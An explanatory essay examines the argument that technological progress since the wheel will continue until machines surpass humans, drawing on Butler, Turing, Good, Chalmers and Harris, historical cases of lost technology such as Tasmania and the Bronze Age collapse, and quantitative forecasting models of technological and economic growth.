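# Will technological progress continue until machines surpass humans? The argument from the long trend, and the setbacks that could break it

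## What is the argument, and who has made it?

The argument from the long trend starts from the observation that, since the invention of the wheel, people have been able to do more and more with their tools, machines and techniques. Its conclusion is that machines will one day exceed humans on every measure that matters, unless a disaster or something else interrupts the trend. Writers have put forward versions of the argument since at least 1863, decades before the first electronic computers, and it still appears in philosophy papers and popular talks. It does not cover whether such machines would be good for anyone.

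### The steps

Let "technological capability" stand for what people can do with the tools, machines and techniques they have. The argument then runs:

1. Technological capability has risen since the invention of the wheel.
2. It will go on rising unless something interrupts it.
3. No human ability is beyond every possible machine.
4. A rise that continues will reach each of those abilities.

So machines will exceed humans on all relevant metrics, unless there is a setback.

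Step 1 is a historical claim that historians can check. The rise was very uneven. Bostrom (2009) notes that tens of thousands of years could pass without much accumulation, and that only in the last couple of centuries could a person expect to see significant technological change in one lifetime. Step 2 is a forecast, which doesn't follow logically from any amount of historical evidence. Step 3 is a philosophical claim about what is possible, and it doesn't predict when anything will happen.

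Step 4 is a substantive claim, part forecast and part philosophy. Machines could keep improving in other areas without ever gaining some human ability, or their gains could keep shrinking until their overall capability levels off below that of humans. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is one attempt to rule out both possibilities. It holds that if research does not effectively cease, it will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

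The phrase "all relevant metrics" also needs defining. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The conclusion above corresponds roughly to AI+. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a machine can qualify whether or not it is conscious. He fixes the human baseline at present-day standards, which matters because people could improve too. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the "Flynn effect"), and Chalmers calculated in a later reply to his commentators that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years.

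Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing. For them, Chalmers restates the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming or doing science. He admits that it is more plausible for some capacities than for others, such as doing science rather than being happy. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on which metrics someone chooses as relevant.

The argument also comes in three strengths, which are easy to confuse. The weakest claim is that machines will surpass humans *some day*. A stronger claim is that they will do so *within centuries*, which is what Chalmers means by "before long". He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades of writing. The strongest claim is *within decades*. Chalmers lists several such forecasts: the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent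 machine by 2000, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity (a runaway rise in machine intelligence) by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed without the predicted events, though Yudkowsky had abandoned his estimate long before 2021.

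If a predicted date passes and machines have not surpassed humans, that counts against the forecaster's estimate of the rate of progress, but not against the claim that machines will surpass humans some day. No missed date can refute that claim, which is as much a weakness as a strength because it makes the claim very hard to test. The trend since the wheel can support at most this undated claim. Predicting a date requires knowing the rate of progress, which has been far from constant over those millennia.

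### From Butler to Harris

The earliest of these statements is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor of *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius" and, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, later put it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the "Book of the Machines". Butler begins with the lever, wedge, screw and pulley, and asks readers to compare them with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. He thought machines had advanced far faster than animals and plants. In his account, human use shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things, and people were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to humans. He thought it was "simply a question of time"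 before machines surpassed humans, though he expected this to happen only "in the course of ages".

Butler's argument includes steps 1 and 2, but he asserts step 3 more than he argues for it. He also saw two ways the rise of machines might fail. Machines could not yet reproduce without people, so if mankind ceased to exist, they would be as badly off as humans would be without their animals, or worse. People could also choose to stop, and Butler called for them to destroy every machine, adding that if this was impossible, humans were already enslaved. It is hard to know how seriously he meant any of this, but a human catastrophe and a deliberate choice to stop are still the two main candidates for what could interrupt technological progress.

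In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) described ways in which computers might learn and improve. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing shared Butler's conclusion but based it on how machines could learn, rather than on technological progress since antiquity.

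Good (1962) added a mechanism, in an early version that imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, he reasoned, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a little more. They could educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, at which point there would be "an explosive development in science". Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called this an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines design still better ones, which then do the same. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (reproduced in organism.earth's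 *All quotes from Irving John Good's* collection).

The argument from the long trend can do without the explosion. Chalmers's version of the case makes it easy to see why, because he splits it into three premises:

- There will be AI.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Good's reasoning supports only the last of these. The claim that machines will surpass humans requires only AI+. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that the explosion dies out, with a 10% gain in intelligence yielding a 5% gain in the next generation of machines and then 2.5%. Even then, machines could already have passed humans through the ordinary work of human engineers. An explosion would change how soon and how far machines pull ahead, which matters a great deal to people who expect machines to surpass humans within decades.

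The best-known recent statement of the argument comes from the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, his answer to the website Edge's annual question, Harris (2015) wrote that for machines to surpass humans, people need only keep producing better computers, and that they will do so unless they destroy themselves or meet their end some other way. He also thought "human level" was a false goal. He argued that because his own computer already had superhuman memory and calculation, a machine with general intelligence would outdo humans at every task for which it is considered intelligent, unless its makers deliberately limited it.

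A year later, in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, a TED talk that also appeared as an article, Harris (2016) asked his audience to picture two doors. Behind door number one, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. Harris suggested that a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause this, but it would have to destroy civilisation as we know it and prevent any improvement in technology "permanently, generation after generation". Behind door number two, people keep improving their machines year after year and eventually build machines smarter than themselves.

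In his recorded TED talk, Harris bases this on three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, which corresponds to step 3. The second is that people will continue to improve their intelligent machines, which is step 2. The third is that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. The numbered argument above doesn't state this last assumption but depends on it, because if the human level were the highest possible, machines could match every human ability but exceed none.

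Harris introduces step 4 by saying that the rate of progress does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". Taken literally, this is false. Suppose the distance from today's machines to the human level is 1, and that successive generations of machines gain 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, each gain half the one before. Progress continues forever, but the total never passes 0.8. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a similar objection to Chalmers's third premise, and Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a smallest gain, δ, for every step. With that stipulation, *n* steps add up to at least *n* × δ, which passes any finite height if *n* is large enough. But the stipulation does not show that real machines will go on improving by at least δ. Harris is right that progress need not be exponential, but the gains must not shrink so fast that their total stays below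 the human level.

Harris's two doors, continued progress or a disaster that ends it, leave out two possibilities. Progress might level off without a disaster because no further discoveries are within reach, or people might decide to stop. Harris quickly dismisses the second possibility, arguing that intelligence is too valuable for anyone to forgo and that there is "no brake to pull", but Chalmers thinks a decision to stop is the most likely obstacle.

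### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with the phrase *absent defeaters*. He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He names three kinds: disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

The definition rests on the idea that people will do something if they are able to do it, want to do it enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. So if they have the ability but don't use it, they must lack either sufficient motive or the right circumstances. *Motivational* defeaters are failures of motive. Most people may not care to build such machines (disinclination), or some may stop others from building them by legal, financial or military means (active prevention). *Situational* defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage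 of energy or money. All of Harris's serious examples are situational.

A critic may suspect that the proviso "absent defeaters" makes the claim empty. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed, took the phrase to mean absent anything that may get in the way, in a piece that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. On that reading, Chalmers would be claiming only that superintelligent machines will arrive unless something stops them, which is true of anything.

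But the definition is narrower than that, because inability doesn't count as a defeater. If humans lack the capacity to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, then nothing has kept them from using a capacity, and Chalmers's first premise is wrong. He is therefore committed to the claim that people will have the capacity within centuries, which could turn out to be false. He admits that the boundary is blurry in places. A lack of resources might prevent people from using a capacity, or might show that they never had it.

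The words "unless there is a setback" in the long-trend argument carry the same risk and need the same care. If every possible end to the rise counts as a setback, step 2 is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. A war that wrecks the laboratories or a treaty that closes them is a setback. But if research carries on at full strength and stops yielding much, the rise has ended without a setback, and step 2 is false.

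*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, mixes the two kinds of obstacle. It lists four "speed bumps" that could slow progress towards AI: an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the depletion of the easiest discoveries, a collapse of society, and disinclination. Collapse and disinclination are defeaters in Chalmers's sense. The end of Moore's law and the depletion of easy discoveries belong to the other group, because they could slow progress even if society stayed intact and people still wanted to build AI.

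Even on the narrow definition, the proviso weakens the conclusion considerably. Prinz (2013), commenting on Chalmers, observed that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and suggested that humans may well destroy themselves first, by disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and was content with the conditional claim. That is a fair defence of a conditional, but anyone who claims without the proviso that machines will surpass humans still has to estimate the odds of an interruption.

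### Delay, reversal and end

How much a setback matters depends on what it does to the rise, and a single cause can do very different amounts of damage. Chalmers mentions that a nuclear war might set technological capacity back enormously, and elsewhere that global warfare might stop technological progress entirely. Three grades are worth keeping apart:

- A setback *delays* the rise when capability stands still, or grows more slowly, for a time and then resumes its climb.
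- It *reverses* the rise when capability falls, so that people must win back what they have lost before they can go further.
- It *ends* the rise when capability never again climbs past the level it had reached, because nobody is left to improve it or because the survivors never manage to, or never choose to.

A thirty-year halt to research would falsify a forecast that machines will surpass humans within decades, but would hardly affect the claim that they will do so within centuries. A collapse that took a thousand years to repair would falsify both. The claim that machines will surpass humans some day would be false only if progress ended permanently before they did, which is why Harris insists on "permanently" when he describes what lies behind door number one. He calls such an event, almost by definition, the worst thing that has ever happened in human history. That is surely right for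 a war or a plague, but it does not follow for a ban that people chose and kept, which would end progress just as permanently without destroying cities.

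## Has technological capability risen steadily since the wheel?

Step 1 of the argument, that technological capability has risen since the invention of the wheel, needs to be true only of the *frontier*, meaning the best that any society in the world can do at a given time. This is because machines that surpassed humans in one country would be enough to make the argument's conclusion true. Capability hasn't risen steadily in every society. Several have lost tools and skills for centuries at a time, but a society that loses a technology doesn't lower the frontier as long as people somewhere else still have it.

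### The wheel

The oldest transport wheel found so far comes from the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia and is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old. Models of vehicles go back further. Excavators in the Carpathian region have found more than 150 clay drinking mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons, made by the Boleráz culture, which carbon dating places at no later than 3600 BC. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) puts the invention earlier still, at about 3900 BC, and credits it to Carpathian copper miners. It suggests that the mugs represent mine carts, because they show no trace of a yoke for animals and their wheels are fixed to the axles, which makes a wagon hard to steer but matters little in a straight tunnel.

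They also propose how the wheel evolved. Loose rollers under a load save effort, but a roller is useless once the load has passed over it, and in a narrow mine someone would have to carry it round to the front. Sockets under the cart would have held the rollers in place, at the cost of some friction. Miners could then have reduced the effort by thinning the middle of each roller into an axle. For a cart of weight *W* (without its wheels), a coefficient of friction μ, an axle of radius *r* and wheels of radius *R*, the pushing force is

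*P* = *W* μ(*r*/*R*) / √(1 + μ²(1 − (*r*/*R*)²)).

If the roller is a plain cylinder, *r* equals *R* and the force is μ*W*. If the axle is a tenth as wide as the wheel, the force falls to roughly a tenth of that. With μ at 0.3, a 100 kg cart would need a push of about 294 newtons on plain rollers and about 28 on these thin axles.

Alacoque and colleagues then simulated a solid roller and had an algorithm change its shape little by little, favouring shapes that were stiff and easy to push. Grooves appeared, deepened and merged, and after 776 rounds the roller had become two wheels on an axle. So a series of small improvements could have led to the wheel. The simulation is weaker evidence that miners took this route, because the researchers had the finished wheel in mind and looked for conditions that would lead an algorithm to it. They also acknowledge there is no direct evidence of rollers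 in the Carpathians. Other scholars favour an origin in northern Turkey in about 3800 BC or, according to The Independent, in Mesopotamia in about 4000 BC.

The argument from the long trend doesn't depend on which date for the wheel is right, since the rival dates differ by only a few centuries in six thousand years. The wheel isn't a special starting point either. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* looks for its forerunners in the weighted discs people used to spin thread thousands of years before the first cart.

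The later history of the wheel shows that a single device is a poor measure of capability. People in what is now southern Mexico made small figurines on wheels before any contact with Europe (Alacoque and colleagues date them to the eighth century BC in one place and AD in another), but archaeologists have found no full-sized carts there. The usual explanation is that the region had no large animals to pull them. Even giving up a technology reduces capability only if people can do less afterwards. In much of the Middle East and North Africa, pack camels displaced wheeled carts for many centuries from late antiquity on. Counting carts would show a long decline, but merchants had switched to transport that needed no roads.

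### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that much of this difference arose because people on the island lost technologies they had once had.

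The Tasmanians may never have had some of these tools, so a difference between two peoples does not prove a loss. Henrich writes that they had "lost, or never developed" them. The direct evidence of loss comes from dated layers of remains. At Rocky Cape there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones show a similar decline. Fish seems once to have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but there are no fish bones from the last 3,800 years before contact, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Bassett, whom Henrich cites, has suggested that the fish bones instead came from the guts of butchered seals, but Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the layers where fish bones stop.

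His explanation is that the island had too few people to keep difficult skills going. In his model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread β, and now and then a lucky one is better. The average skill *z* then changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

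The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having an exceptional person to copy, and it grows with *N* because the best of many people is usually better than the best of a few. Setting Δ*z* to zero gives the minimum number of learners needed to sustain a skill, *e*^(α/β − 0.577). Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α/β, so they need more learners, about 620 at a ratio of 7 and about 1,670 at a ratio of 8.

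Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners. He starts from 4,000 inhabitants, leaves out children and older people, and halves the number because men and women did different work. With 800 learners, the Tasmanians would keep the easier of the two skills and gradually lose the harder one, which 4,000 learners could have sustained. The model can therefore explain why their stone tools became somewhat finer over the millennia while their bone tools disappeared.

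Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices. Grease may have kept out the cold better than clothing, and seals and seabirds may have made fishing not worth the effort. Henrich disagrees and points to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate and also hunted seals, yet had fishing lines, nets, bows, sewn clothing and proper canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north, as his model would predict.

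The model has had critics from early on. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read pointed to small populations that kept highly complex technologies. Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), but the dispute continued. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) objected that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the link between population and skill disappears if people learn only from parents or copy whatever is most common. The paper also reviewed eight studies that had tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex toolkits. Only two supported the model's prediction, while four found that complexity varied with environmental risk instead.

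Their most damaging claim here is that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A person makes one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which is easier than making the woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters that Tasmanians kept making. If they are right, the Tasmanians gave up an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

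*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues from the same year, defended the model. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*, which slows change but leaves the minimum number of learners the same. This version assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents, which seems generous. The reply also objects that several of the negative studies counted the people in one group, when what matters is the number of people who share knowledge. Laboratory experiments have had mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups built up more skill, but in the paper-plane experiment of *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who had one earlier plane to learn from improved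 over the generations, while those who had two or four did not.

But the reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and says the theory depends little on this one case. So Tasmania is good evidence that a people can abandon a useful tool for thousands of years, but much weaker evidence that their overall capability declined. Either way, the technological frontier did not move, because people on the mainland went on making bone tools and catching fish.

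### The Bronze Age and Roman declines

Greece is a clearer case of loss. Until about 1200 BC, clerks in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and Crete kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Then fires destroyed most of the palaces, during a wave of destruction around the eastern Mediterranean that historians call the Late Bronze Age collapse. (A *collapse* is a rapid, lasting loss of population, organisation and technical capability.) Archaeologists have found no Linear B from the centuries that followed. Greeks began to write again in about the eighth century BC, in an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians.

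The lack of tablets does not prove that writing had died out in Greece, because clay tablets survive mainly where a fire happened to bake them, and any writing on wood or leather would have rotted. But the new alphabet took nothing from Linear B, which suggests that by then nobody in Greece could read the old script. Few people had ever been able to read it, and the palaces employed the clerks and needed the accounts, so when the palaces were gone, nobody was left to teach or use the script. Egyptians and Mesopotamians went on writing throughout, and the Greeks later got writing back from their neighbours.

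The decline of Rome was larger and slower. Nobody at the time kept production statistics, so researchers rely on proxies, physical traces that rise and fall with the activity they want to measure. One is lead in the Greenland ice. Roman smelters released lead into the air when they extracted silver from lead ores. Wind carried some of it to Greenland, where it fell with the snow and was trapped in layers of ice that scientists can date. Lead levels were high in the early Empire, fell in the second century AD and stayed low for centuries. The number of datable shipwrecks in the Mediterranean also peaks in the late Republic or early Empire and then declines.

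Both proxies can mislead. The amount of lead in the ice depends on the location of the mines and the direction of the wind, as well as on how much ore people smelted. Divers find ancient wrecks mostly by their cargoes of clay jars, so if merchants switched to barrels, which rot, the count of wrecks would fall even if trade did not. Since the two measures have unrelated flaws, their rough agreement makes a real decline likely. But they measure how much people mined and shipped, which can fall because customers are poor or roads are unsafe, even if miners and sailors are as skilled as before.

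Pottery comes closer to measuring skill, because it survives almost indefinitely and the walls of a pot show whether the potter used a wheel. In Britain, wheel-made pottery disappeared in the fifth century and did not return for more than two centuries. Britain had lost an ordinary technique, and with it a use of the wheel. But potters on the Continent kept their wheels, and in the centuries after the western empire fell, Chinese craftsmen developed woodblock printing and gunpowder. The world's best technology therefore probably did not decline steeply over this period, even though Roman capability did.

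### Lost machines

In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* (The Technium), the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims that societies hardly ever give up a working technology without replacing it with something better. He lists four exceptions. The first is Greek fire, a Byzantine weapon that burned on water. Only a few people knew the recipe, and it was lost when they died. The second is the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze device from around 100 BC that predicted eclipses and the positions of heavenly bodies. Divers found its corroded remains in a Greek shipwreck two thousand years later. The other two are a medical encyclopedia by the Persian physician al-Razi, which Kelly says survives only in a Latin translation, and firearms, which he says the Japanese gave up for two centuries.

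The last two examples are weaker than Kelly makes them. Arabic manuscripts of al-Razi's book survive, and many guns stayed in use in Japan, for instance among farmers who shot at animals in their fields. That would make losses even rarer than he thinks. The Antikythera mechanism, however, suggests that losses may be more common, because historians can count only those that left a trace. Bronze was valuable scrap, so such devices had little chance of surviving on land, and without one shipwreck nobody today would suspect that Greek craftsmen could cut such gears. Kelly also says that nothing matched the mechanism until the clocks of the eighteenth century, which is probably too late, since European clockmakers were building elaborate astronomical clocks in the fourteenth. The mechanism is still the best candidate for a fall in the frontier itself, because there is no sign that anyone elsewhere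 could build such a thing in the intervening centuries. But the fall was in one narrow craft, and historians cannot tell from a single find how long the craft lasted or how many people practised it.

Kelly offers four reasons why technology rarely goes backwards. Large systems are hard to change once built. America's electricity network, for example, has kept its voltage standards since 1900. Inventions also create demand for one another. Textile machines needed steam engines, which needed coal and iron, which needed railways. His third reason is that engineers design machines to work with less and less human control, though this seems to have little to do with whether technology goes backwards. His last reason, which he considers the most important, is that complex systems organise themselves out of stable parts.

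He explains the last one with a fable by the economist Herbert Simon. Two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus adds one part at a time, and an unfinished watch falls apart if he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so on, so an interruption makes her lose only the unit she is working on. If each step carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch and Hora about 1,200. (Kelly gives a one-in-ten chance and a ratio of 4,000, but that chance would make the ratio astronomically larger.) Similarly, a society that forgets how to make a complicated machine seldom has to start from nothing, because it still has the metalworking, tools and arithmetic that went into the machine.

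This is a plausible explanation of why losses stop somewhere, but it rests on an analogy rather than a measurement. The argument about mutual demand is less reassuring, because technologies that support each other can also fail together, as the palaces and the script did in Greece. Kelly acknowledges this when he asks readers to recall everything that stops working in a power cut.

### How fast the frontier rose

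Population growth gives a rough idea of how fast technology improved. Before industrialization, most people farmed and lived close to subsistence, so better crops and tools tended to increase the population. Bostrom gives world population at four dates, and the number of doublings between two dates is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later population to the earlier one.

| Period | Population | Doublings | Average doubling time |
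|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago to AD 1 | 5 million to 200 million | 5.3 | about 1,500 years |
| AD 1 to 1835 | 200 million to 1 billion | 2.3 | about 790 years |
| 1835 to 2007 | 1 billion to 6.6 billion | 2.7 | about 63 years |

The last doubling took about a twenty-fourth as long as the first. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the economist Robert Heilbroner observed that the papyri and clay tablets of the first kingdoms never mention any expectation that the material conditions of life would change. The slow pace of the early period may explain why they don't.

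Population is a flawed measure of technology. A plague can kill a third of a country without destroying any techniques, and people who grow richer may choose to have fewer children. Population also badly understates the change in the twentieth century. By Bostrom's figures, the world economy grew by some 3,700% in that century, doubling about every 19 years, while output per person rose by some 860%. The table also has only four dates, so it can't show what happened between them, such as the decline of Rome, which falls entirely within the second row.

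Technological capability has risen since the wheel, but not steadily. Some regions fell back for centuries, and the world's best technology barely improved for thousands of years before improving very fast. The record supports the weaker claim that over any span of a few thousand years, the best technology in the world became more capable. Bostrom calls this overall pattern "unmistakable" while granting that some regions stagnated or regressed. The pattern is enough for the version of the argument that doesn't predict a date. How far it justifies a forecast is a separate, statistical question.

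### Why losses stayed regional

Bostrom observes that every collapse in history has been local, and that other advanced societies survived to carry on where the fallen one had stopped. This is partly because the causes were local and, for most of history, societies were too far apart to fail together. A rising sea isolated one island, for example, and the fires of 1200 BC did not reach China.

The other part is that knowledge had already spread. By the time a region lost a technique, people elsewhere usually had it too and could bring it back, as the Phoenicians did with writing in Greece. Techniques that only a few people knew could be lost more easily. The recipe for Greek fire was a military secret, and the Antikythera mechanism was probably the work of a handful of workshops. The knowledge of how to make both was lost. This fits Henrich's idea that the number of people who share a skill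 matters, but it doesn't depend on his equation, because a skill known to so few people is at risk under any theory of learning.

Political organisation shows a similar pattern. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often become smaller and simpler, sometimes through several cycles of expansion and collapse, but that increases in complexity appear more common than decreases.

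These two protections conflict. Trade and communication spread knowledge to more people, but they also make societies depend on one another, and Bostrom suggests that this growing interdependence could make civilisation as a whole vulnerable in a way it was not before. Past losses all happened while other people were beyond the disaster's reach, so they give little evidence of what would follow a disaster that reached everybody.

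## How much does a long trend tell us about the future?

The historical record alone cannot justify step 2 of the argument, the forecast that technological capability will keep rising unless something interrupts it. The forecast also depends on the assumption that whatever caused the past rise will keep working. We can check that assumption by asking how accurate people's forecasts would have been in the past if they had extended the trends of their day. We can also try to explain the rise and ask whether its causes will last.

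### Trends in single technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and aluminium, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasting rules by *hindcasting*, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year, using it to forecast the following years, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

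Of the rules, *Wright's law* gave the best forecasts, with *Moore's law* close behind. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from his study of aeroplanes, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cost is then proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is the number of units ever made. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, in proportion to *e*^(−*at*).

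Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, while under Wright's law they fall because people learn by making things, so the learning stops when production stops. The two rules are hard to tell apart with hindcasts because the production of nearly every technology in the data grew exponentially. If *x* grows in proportion to *e*^(*gt*), then *e*^(−*at*) is proportional to *x*^(−*a*/*g*), and both rules give the same forecast. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules usually erred in the same direction. A setback such as a war that closed the factories would stop progress under Wright's law but not under Moore's, and the data contain few large falls in production that could show which is right.

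Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed trend μ plus a random shock *n*, which has a standard deviation σ. A forecaster with *m* years of data takes the average yearly change as the trend and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

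σ²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate over the next τ years. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the trend. That estimate has a variance of σ²/*m*, and an error in the yearly rate becomes τ times as large after τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ².

Suppose the forecaster has 20 years of data and σ is 0.1, which is about what Farmer and Lafond found for technologies whose cost falls by 10% a year. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 20) = 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.63, so the actual cost will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of *e*^0.63, or about 1.9. For a forecast 100 years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (100 + 500) = 6, and the typical factor is about 12.

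Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts of past results, each using only six years of earlier data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the typical factors in the example to about 2.4 at 20 years and 28 at 100 years.

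Even a forecast error of a factor of 28 is small compared with the trend over a century. A cost that falls by 10% a year, in logarithmic terms, falls by a factor of about 22,000 in that time. If the forecast were too optimistic by a factor of 28, the technology would still become almost 800 times cheaper. The direction of such a trend is therefore much easier to forecast than its size, which helps the version of the long-trend argument that gives no date.

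But the calculation for 100 years assumes that μ stays constant, which is what a sceptic doubts. Farmer and Lafond's main tests stopped at 20 years, and their check of longer horizons reached only 73. They had also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. They found that technologies that have been improving tend to keep improving, which is a weaker claim than that technologies in general improve.

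The rules are also less consistent when researchers apply them to whole economies. In *Technological knowledge progress*, a study of 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017, one rule implied that the rate of progress would double in about five years, while Wright's law implied that slow learning would delay the doubling by 18 years. The studies of single technologies track the cost of products that already exist, so they can't show whether anyone will work out how to build an intelligent machine, even though cheaper transistors make one easier to build.

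### Curves for the whole of history

Some economists have tried to fit a single model to the output of the whole world since prehistory. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history as a series of *growth modes*, each of which grows exponentially and much faster than the one before. In the simplest version, world output is a sum of terms,

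*W*(*t*) = *c*₁2^(*t*/*d*₁) + *c*₂2^(*t*/*d*₂) + …,

where each *d* is a doubling time. A fast-growing term can start so small that nobody notices it, and then overtake the rest. In the version Hanson prefers, he combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is large, the new mode takes over suddenly, and if *a* is close to zero, it takes over gradually. A 2000 revision of the paper gives these values:

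| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The date for industry is late because the transition to it was very gradual (*a* is 0.094). Farming replaced hunting more abruptly (*a* is 2.4), perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour.

Hanson then asked what would happen if another mode followed. Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. In the last version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote of a doubling time in days and said that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century. The caution is justified, because he was generalising from only two changes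 of mode and a comparison with the growth of animal brains. His estimates of the date also vary widely with the method. If each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next one arrives, the next should have come in 1976 or 1996, but other methods give dates between 2067 and 2120.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one continuous law instead of separate modes. In its simplest form, the growth rate of world output *y* depends on the size of the economy:

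growth rate = *sy*^*B*.

If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, which mathematicians call *hyperbolic* growth. The solution is

*y*(*t*) = [*sB*(*t*ᶜ − *t*)]^(−1/*B*),

which becomes infinite at the date *t*ᶜ. With data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68 and the one after that 47, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 315 years.

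Roodman's full model adds random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can shift the course of history. He had hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, when he started the model from the economy of 2019, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047, and the chance that it never would was about 1 in 10^69.

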